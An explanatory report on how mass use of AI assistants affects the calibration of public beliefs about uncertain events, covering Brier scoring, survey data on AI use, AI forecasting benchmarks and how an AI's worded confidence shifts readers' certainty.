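# How mass use of AI advice affects the calibration of public beliefs about uncertain events

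## What it means for a public to be well calibrated, and how many people now ask AI

People hold beliefs about uncertain events, such as whether a ceasefire will last, whether prices will rise faster next year, or who will win an election. A public is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often such events happen, so that events people think 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. People used to form these beliefs from newspapers, broadcasters, friends and their own hunches. Many now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, or read the short AI-written summaries that search engines place above their links. Because a handful of assistants answer a very large number of people, a mistake or a habit of sounding too sure in one of them can affect a whole population at once, and so can an improvement.

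To find out which of these is happening, researchers need a way to score beliefs.

### Scoring a probability

A probability judgment is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) that a person attaches to a claim that will turn out true or false. A single judgment is hard to fault. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, it may have been one of the three days in ten when no rain was expected. Calibration is a property of many judgments taken together. A person is perfectly calibrated if, for every *p* they use, the things they give a *p* percent chance come true *p* percent of the time. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment on how people learn to judge probabilities, uses this standard definition.

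The usual measure for probability judgments is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

Suppose a person says 80% on a long run of questions, and 60% of them come true. When the event happens the gap is 0.2, which squares to 0.04. When it doesn't, the gap is 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The expected score is

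$$0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times 0.64 = 0.28.$$

Had the same person said 60% each time, the score would have been

$$0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24.$$

The difference of 0.04 is due to miscalibration and equals the square of the gap between 80% and 60%. No single forecast would have scored better than 60%, so a person who wants a good score has no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

That leaves 0.24 which better calibration cannot remove. To see where it comes from, sort the judgments into groups by the probability stated. Let group *k* hold $n_k$ of the $N$ judgments, with stated probability $p_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of that group that came true. Let $\bar{o}$ be the share of all the events that came true. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

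$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, so despite the name, a high value is bad and zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well the person tells likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

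The person in the example gave every question the same probability and so had no resolution. Another person might sort the same questions into two equal groups, one where 90% of the events happen and one where 30% do. Overall, 60% still happen.

| What the forecaster says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
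| 60% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the likely pile, 30% on the unlikely pile | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% on the likely pile, 10% on the unlikely pile | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |

If 60% of events happen, a forecaster who says 60% for every event is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because the forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who says 100% for the likely events and 10% for the unlikely ones can be overconfident, meaning more certain than their accuracy warrants, and still forecast much better overall. So an AI adviser could make people's calibration slightly worse but leave them better informed, if it helped them tell likely events from unlikely ones. It could also improve their calibration but leave them less informed, by teaching everyone to say "about 60%" for every event.

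People are often poorly calibrated even when they know something about the question. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged from images the chance that each of a set of white blood cells was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Before seeing any AI output, they put about 70% of the cells on the right side of 50%, yet almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Their reliability was about 0.065 and their resolution between 0.047 and 0.059. Half the cells were blasts, so the uncertainty was 0.25. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives a Brier score of roughly 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, because their overconfidence more than cancelled their skill. The novices were judging known facts about images, so the result applies to future events only by analogy.

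The same experiment distinguishes two kinds of miscalibration: over-extremity, which is giving probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, and over-prediction, which is giving probabilities that are too high across the whole range. The novices' miscalibration was nearly all over-extremity. On the curve the researchers fitted to the answers, a judgment of 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about two in three.

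### One person and the crowd

One can score a public's forecasts person by person and look at the typical result, or average everyone's probabilities into a crowd forecast and score that. The two scores don't always move together.

Suppose two people with separate sources of information consider the same 200 events, of which 100 happen. Each person expects the correct outcome 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Of the 100 events that happen, both people expect 49, they disagree about 42, and neither expects the other 9. Of the 100 that don't happen, both expect 9, they disagree about 42, and neither expects the other 49. So both people expect 58 events, and 49 of those, or 84%, happen. Events that neither expects happen 16% of the time, and events they disagree about happen half the time.

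Suppose both people are overconfident. Each says 84% when expecting the event and 16% when not, but is right only 70% of the time. Each is miscalibrated, with a reliability of about 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.23. Their average forecast is 84% when both expect the event, 16% when neither does, and 50% when they disagree. These averages closely match how often the event happens in each case, so the crowd forecast is almost perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.181.

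Suppose an adviser then makes them less confident, so each says 70% or 30% instead. Each person is now perfectly calibrated, and the individual Brier score improves from 0.23 to 0.21. But when both people expect the event, the crowd's average forecast is 70%, although the event happens 84% of the time in those cases. The crowd's reliability worsens from about zero to 0.012, and its Brier score from 0.181 to 0.193.

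The reason is that agreement between people with separate information is itself evidence, and a plain average throws it away. In the example each person's overconfidence happened to make up for the loss. Run the story backwards, and people become more overconfident while their average improves. (Had both people asked the same assistant, their agreement would have meant much less, since both could be repeating its mistake.)

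Which of the two scores matters depends on who acts on the belief. A family deciding whether to leave before a hurricane acts on its own estimate, so a well-calibrated national average doesn't help it. An official who reads a survey average, or a trader who reads a market price, relies on something closer to the crowd forecast. An experiment showing that individual AI users become better calibrated is therefore relevant to the family, but it doesn't show whether the crowd forecast also improves.

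### Calibration, sameness and confidence

A common worry about AI advice is that everyone will end up thinking alike. Homogenization, a fall in the differences between people's beliefs, is worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose that 60% of a set of events will happen, and that half the public gives each event a 40% chance while the other half gives it 80%. Everyone is 20 points off, but the average forecast, 60%, is exactly right. If everyone then adopts an assistant's forecast of 60%, each person's calibration error disappears and the average stays the same. If the assistant's forecast is 90% instead, each person is 30 points off, and so is the average. Disagreement disappears in both cases, so a researcher who measured only the spread of opinion could not tell them apart.

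People can be miscalibrated without being overconfident, like those who said 40% in that example, who leaned mildly in the wrong direction. Someone who moves from 60% to 90% after talking to an assistant has become overconfident only if the events in question happen less than 90% of the time. If the assistant supplied good information, the extra confidence is justified. A public can also be underconfident, and advice that made people less certain would then worsen their calibration even as it reduced their overconfidence.

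The kind of belief also matters. A good assistant with a search tool can look up a known fact and get it right, so a user who becomes nearly certain may be well calibrated, but nobody can look up next year's inflation rate. An opinion on whether a tax is fair has no outcome to check it against, so calibration does not apply to it, though researchers can measure whether such opinions grow more alike or more strongly held. A finding about opinions therefore can't substitute for one about forecasts, even though opinions are much easier to study.

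### How many people ask

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Norway, Finland, Japan, Australia and Argentina. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by the report's lead author, states that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week. The figure was 11% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, when getting information overtook making images and other media as the main use (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 2025). The trend covers only the six countries surveyed in all three years, according to notes on the report in fg-zettelkasten (2026), an online research notebook. According to the same notes, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people per country online between August 14 and September 28, 2026, using quotas to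 match each population instead of a random sample. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the rise of 14 points in a year is much larger than that.

"Getting information" covers several uses. Simon reports that in the six countries, 24% of people had used AI to research a topic, 20% for advice and 18% to answer factual questions. Only 9% had used it for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. In a wider international survey, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

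In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults conducted between August 24 and 30, 2026, 15% said they get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Another 20% said they do so rarely, and 65% said they never do.

Far more people come across AI answers than ask for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) puts the share of US adults who see such summaries at least sometimes at 77%. The 2025 figures add up to 65%, though Eddy notes that some of the rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. Fewer people seem to read them. In June 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) put the share of US adults who read Google's AI Overviews at 60%. The summaries probably still matter more for calibration than chatbots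 do. Seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, and *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Wang and Reed, 2026) found that they often do so to learn more about a story or check whether it is true. People checking a story can still change their minds, and an AI summary may now be the first thing they see. Breaking news is often an exception, because Google withholds the summaries from some of those searches, as the Reuters Institute notes.

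None of this measures how many people ask an AI what is going to happen. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) has the closest figure, reporting that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Most of them had asked about candidates or issues, which is different from asking who would win.

Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see information there that they think is inaccurate. That is about a fifth of all US adults. In the same survey, 36% of chatbot news users found it difficult to tell what is true, 29% found it easy and 34% were not sure, according to Plainspoke (2026), an AI-written and human-edited newsletter that relayed Pew's results. The year before, more were unsure (42%) and fewer found it difficult (33%) or easy (24%), according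 to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*.

The 57% reflects errors that users noticed, so it should not be read as an error rate. Users spot an error only if they already knew better or checked, and the errors that do the damage go unnoticed. The figure could rise because assistants got worse, people used them more, or people became more alert to errors.

Trust is just as hard to interpret. Simon reports that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers, but only 21% of users gave better reliability as a reason for using AI, while 64% named speed and ease. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 44% of chatbot users said they trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Whether any of these people trust AI too much depends on how often it is right, which the respondents could not know.

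These surveys show that the audience for AI is large and growing quickly, and that much of it came to AI through search engines. They don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. To measure that, researchers would have to collect people's probabilities for clearly defined events, with and without AI advice, and compare them with what happened.

An AI forecast affects public belief in several steps, each of which can add or remove error. The assistant makes an estimate and puts it into words that may sound more or less certain than is justified. A reader compares the forecast with what they already thought and moves toward it partly, fully or not at all. The reader's belief then combines with those of other people, many of whom asked the same assistant, through conversations, votes and market prices.

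## How accurate and well calibrated AI forecasts are

By late 2026, the best AI forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. They came from systems that combine a language model with search, repeated runs and statistical corrections. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT usually gets a single run of a model without most of these additions. There is less evidence on how good those answers are, and much of it is discouraging.

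### How a forecasting system works

If a user asks a chat assistant how likely a ceasefire is to last until March, then asks again in a new conversation, the two answers may differ. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe this instability in single runs of the system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Some runs miss a key piece of information, others use the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind usually happen), and a few produce an odd answer by chance.

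Forecasting systems get around this by doing the work several times and combining the results. Many first break the question into smaller ones. Cassi AI's system, which led the main public benchmark in July 2026, generates sub-questions and search queries, collects recent material and filters out anything old or irrelevant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the ceasefire, the sub-questions might cover how long similar ceasefires have lasted and whether either army is moving troops.

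In the Bridgewater system, several copies of the model research the question separately. Each copy chooses its own searches, using what it finds to pick the next ones, and ends with a probability. A plain average of these probabilities is surprisingly hard to improve on. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, that number was substantially less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Giving a supervisor model a narrower job worked better. It looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches again to resolve them (often by checking a fact or a base rate), and then produces a forecast.

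The last step is recalibration. Language models tend to hedge toward 50%. When an event's true chance is 85%, a model might put it at 60%, and when the outcome is already certain it may still stop at 95%. Alur and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training on human feedback. They correct it with Platt scaling, which bends forecasts along a fitted curve, usually away from 50%. In its simplest form the correction raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

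$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^a$$

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, 90% becomes 99%, and 50% stays at 50%. The formula can also recover information lost in a plain average. In the earlier example of two people who both say 70%, squaring the odds raises their average to 84%, which is how often the event happens. Builders have to choose *a* using past questions with known outcomes, because too large a value makes hedged forecasts overconfident.

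Most winners of the bot tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus also average several forecasts, recalibrate them and cap extreme probabilities, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. *FutureEval* estimates that a good system of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but only when the model is already strong.

### Against the best human forecasters

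AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The main benchmark for this comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two types of question. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from statistical series and other records. One example is whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One of these is whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a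 certain date.

Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. A forecaster who matches the market scores zero, and one who does better than the market gets a negative score.

In July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, so the observed gap would not be unusual if the two were equally accurate. It was between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on an early leaderboard for dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with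 an AI lead.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 21, 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 Brier points. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, but on different questions two years later. Comparing the two figures makes sense only if the market was about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024, which nobody has shown.

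Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in this, but the complaint is reasonable because randomized trials have found that teams of forecasters outperform individuals. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really dataset questions.

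Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on the eve of the election, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The comparison covered only 16 races on one night, with Alaska still uncalled, and included no AI. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

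Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In its newest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

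| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a difference of 0.26 points corresponds to giving the right outcome a probability of 70% instead of 69.8%. The 20 points of mid-2025 correspond to giving it 70% instead of 57%.

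Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of the ten in the spring. The questions are also short-term. Those in the spring tournament all resolved within about five months, so these results can't show how well the bots forecast the next decade.

Small teams of bots did better than large ones. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, roughly equivalent to giving 62% where the professionals gave 70%. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but performance fell as the team grew beyond ten and levelled off at about 50 bots, according to Metaculus. Taking the median cancels errors in different directions, so the weaker bots must have made many of the same errors.

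Humans and AI also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup by late August. In it, de Neufville withdraws his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, but readers can check the standings on the public leaderboard.

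### The market-price objection

The most serious objection to ForecastBench is that a model can score well on its market questions by repeating the market price. On the main leaderboard, the prompt includes the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5, the best model on the board in October 2025, did almost exactly that. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained in July 2026 that the institute that runs ForecastBench still hadn't shown whether the newer systems forecast independently of the market price.

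ForecastBench now converts Brier scores into an index on which an uninformed guess scores 50% and a perfect forecast scores 100%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who simply repeated the market price given in the prompt would have scored 70.9% in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, so even with the price they did slightly worse than if they had repeated it unchanged.

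The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, both well above the copying line. But after correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of 527 entries demonstrably beat the market. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be exempt from this correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their reputation elsewhere, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because of its score on what were presumably many of the same questions.

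Still, copying probably doesn't explain the parity result. The superforecasters also had the market price, and some wrote that they relied on it, so it helped both sides. On 1,610 questions from active prediction markets, the Bridgewater system did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone, so the system must have picked up some information that the price lacked. When the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, however, the system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers, according to Good Judgment.

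Copying prediction-market prices is much less of a problem for the public than for a benchmark. These markets are fairly accurate, so someone who asks an AI about the next interest-rate decision and gets the market's number has a good forecast. But most things people want to know about the future, such as whether their employer will cut jobs next year, have no market. Without a market price to copy, the institute's baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time.

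### What an ordinary user gets

Most people who consult an AI would otherwise rely on their own guess, so for them AI forecasts should be compared with the public's forecasts rather than with superforecasters'. ForecastBench (2025) reports that on 498 questions from 2024, the general public's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.121, and the superforecasters' median had 0.096. The public was further behind on dataset questions (0.153 against 0.118) than on market questions (0.089 against 0.074). These are crowd forecasts, and a typical member of the public probably did worse. By October 2025, the public's median had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd as AI models overtook it. But those models' prompts included the market price or the latest value of the statistic in question, which chat users seldom supply.

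In spring 2026 Metaculus tested something closer to a plain assistant by giving 65 versions of various models the same single prompt, along with a summary of recent news for the leading ones. It told the models to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the question could end in "yes" or "no", and to lean toward the status quo. In every earlier season at least one of these simple bots finished in the top ten of the bot tournament. This time only one made the top 20, so elaborate systems seem to be pulling ahead.

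Another of the simple bots, which used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. With a single well-designed prompt, the bot beat most casual entrants but finished behind most of the committed ones.

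Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems, and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. That may be right for tournament questions, which have a deadline and exact rules for what counts as "yes", but people rarely ask an assistant anything so precise. "Will the economy get worse?" doesn't define "worse" or set a deadline, so the model has to fill in both, and different users may get answers to different questions.

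*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and compared them with what happened. The forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. Yet ChatGPT did about as well as standard methods in backtests, where the prompt tells the model to forecast as if it were living at some earlier date. This is probably because the model had already seen the later inflation figures in training and couldn't reliably ignore them. The paper dates from February 2026, so it is weak evidence about the assistants available in December. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any claim about AI forecasting that comes from backtests without strict controls.

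Search helps strong systems a great deal with the problem of staleness, and Alur and colleagues found that forecast quality is closely tied to search quality. But Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, a paper mainly about planted news, found that even genuine news can make a forecast worse. They gave small open models 500 market questions, with and without news articles from the 60 days before the forecast. Only 15% of the questions ended in "yes". Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

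| Forecast | Average probability | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.183 |
| Model with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.343 |
| Model with news, stricter filtering and a prompt stressing base rates | 39% | 0.184 | 0.242 |
| 15% on every question | 15% | 0.127 | 0 |

The news helped the model a little in telling likely events from unlikely ones. The chance that it rated an event that happened above one that didn't rose from about 71% to 72%. But the articles also raised its forecasts in general. Its average forecast was 20% when no articles were left after filtering and 46% when three to five were. The model appears to treat any article on the subject as strong evidence that the event will happen. As a result, it scored worse than it would have by always forecasting 15%, the share of such events that occur.

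These models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which may handle news much better. The mechanism is still a concern because people often ask an assistant about an event when it is in the news. If consumer assistants had even a mild form of this bias, they would lead everyone who asked about a much-discussed event to think it more likely than it is.

Lu and Zhang also ran the same forecaster twice on each question, changing only the random seed. Its answers differed by six percentage points on average, even though each was already the median of five attempts. This random variation matters to the person who gets a bad answer, but it largely cancels out across a million users. Systematic errors, such as overrating whatever is in the news or hedging toward 50%, don't cancel out.

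Tournament scores don't show how well calibrated consumer assistants are, because they combine calibration with resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. A raw model could distinguish them well and still give probabilities too close to 50%. Builders of forecasting systems can correct this with a simple calculation, but ordinary chat users see the uncorrected number. This evidence suggests that an assistant's probabilities are more likely to be too cautious than too extreme. None of these studies compared a large set of everyday answers from ChatGPT or Gemini with what later happened, which would be the most relevant measurement for public beliefs.

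People often want to know what would happen if, for example, a different party won an election. Such conditional questions are harder for AI than the ones in tournaments. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year before Alexander wrote, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

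Forecasts about AI itself have been poor too. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it did. One such surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Because the best humans and the best AI systems made the same mistake, a benchmark that only compared them with each other would have shown them performing equally well without revealing the error.

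## How the certainty an AI expresses changes the certainty of its reader

Even an accurate forecast can mislead people if its wording sounds more or less certain than the forecast is. We can see where certainty gets lost or added by separating three quantities. A language model's internal probability is the probability it computes for an answer while producing text. Researchers can read this number directly from many models on multiple-choice questions. The expressed certainty is how sure the written answer sounds. The reader's certainty is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right.

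Suppose a model assigns its chosen answer an internal probability of 60%, which readers can't see. One reader who sees the answer stated without qualification may be 95% sure of it, while another who sees it described as "likely" may be 75% sure.

### From a probability to a sentence

The confidence a model states in an answer loses much of the information in its internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 downloadable models, which rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the average correlation between these ratings and the internal probabilities was only 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers averaged over whole tasks and models. Readers need to know which particular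 answers to doubt, and the ratings carry very little information about that, though they carry some about which tasks and models deserve more confidence.

Many models give nearly the same confidence rating whatever the question, and smaller models often answered 8 or 10. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to make the ratings less accurate as probabilities. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.19 for raw models and 0.29 for trained ones. The questions had known answers, and the models are not the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

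This is consistent with the finding that models hedge their forecasts toward 50%, because a forecast and a confidence rating are about different things. For example, an assistant can give a ceasefire a cautious 60% chance and still sound sure of every fact it offers in support.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven newer models that write out their reasoning before answering and found that reasoning training alone did not bring their wording closer to their internal confidence. It also found that different ways of estimating internal confidence gave different results for the same text, so a model may have no single internal probability for its words to express.

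Most everyday answers contain no confidence rating, and often no hedge. While preparing material for an experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model's default responses lacked words such as "might" and "possibly". Assistants also say "I don't know" less often than they used to, so readers get fewer explicit warnings of uncertainty.

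### What "likely" means to a reader

When an answer does include a hedge, readers disagree about what it means. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Interpretations of "possible" vary even more. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

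If an assistant tells a million people that a recession is "possible", they will come away with different probabilities, many of them far from the model's.

Readers can also misread an AI's words in the same direction, which shifts the crowd's average belief. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 probability words and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but generally gave them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' numbers were on average roughly five points higher than people's.

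Someone who reads "unlikely" in an AI answer tends to picture a smaller chance than the model uses the word for. If the model uses it for 25%, the reader might think of 20%. The same shift would lower a "likely" of 75% to 70%. Readers therefore underestimate the chance that things will happen. This differs from general overconfidence because it makes them too extreme about unlikely events but too cautious about likely ones.

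This argument assumes that models choose words the same way they interpret them. To check, Petridis and colleagues had each model turn a number into a word and later turn the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, was off by an average of 27 points, slightly worse than if it had answered 50 every time.

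Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, argue that printing a number next to the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", should make interpretations more consistent, though writers often leave the numbers out. But readers can misunderstand numbers too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about confidence displays such as "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, a belief that would give users less reason to check it themselves. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

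### How sure readers become

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the probability a model internally assigned to its answer and how certain readers were that the answer was correct. They showed people a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

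When people read the models' default explanations, their confidence in the answers was much worse calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. They also had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' internal probability was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

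The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. In ordinary use, more of the answers are correct, so readers probably overrate them by less.

A further experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence but did not help people pick out the correct answers. Readers seem to have taken a fluent hundred-word paragraph as evidence that the answer was correct.

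Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" for a low one and "I am sure" for a high one. Readers in these cases were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. For beliefs about the future, though, better calibration would be useful by itself. Someone who learns that an election forecast is uncertain can't look up the winner, but can stay 55% confident in the predicted result instead of becoming 90% confident.

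Honest wording can't fully show readers which answers are wrong, because the model's internal probabilities are an imperfect guide to that. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with well-calibrated confidence gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it is least confident in, it would have to discard more than half of its correct answers.

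Confidence displays had much weaker effects in an experiment by Warren and colleagues. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no display. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They trusted percentages least of all the formats.

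The results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because participants who judged 40 answers could compare "I am not sure" with "I am sure", whereas those who saw a single screenshot could not. Seeing a single screenshot is probably closer to how people encounter confidence labels in practice.

The effect of the display format on trust disappeared once Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer was correct. But someone who asks what inflation will be next year won't find out for a year whether the answer was correct, and the format can affect their trust in it until then.

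Wu and colleagues measured how people's own beliefs changed, which neither experiment above did. In their study, 304 US adults rated each of 24 claims from 0 to 100%, read an AI response to it, and rated the claim again. Half the claims were factual and half were opinions. Each response contained either a little or a lot of supporting detail, and its wording was hedged ("might"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

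| Wording of the AI response | Average move toward the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points |
| Plain | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points |

More detail added about 3.7 points in the researchers' statistical model. Plain wording also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged wording did, while emphatic wording had no clear effect on switching. Plain wording, the AI's default, was the most persuasive of the three styles. People moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged responses, compared with 17.6% of plain ones. Some of them had misread which side the AI was on.

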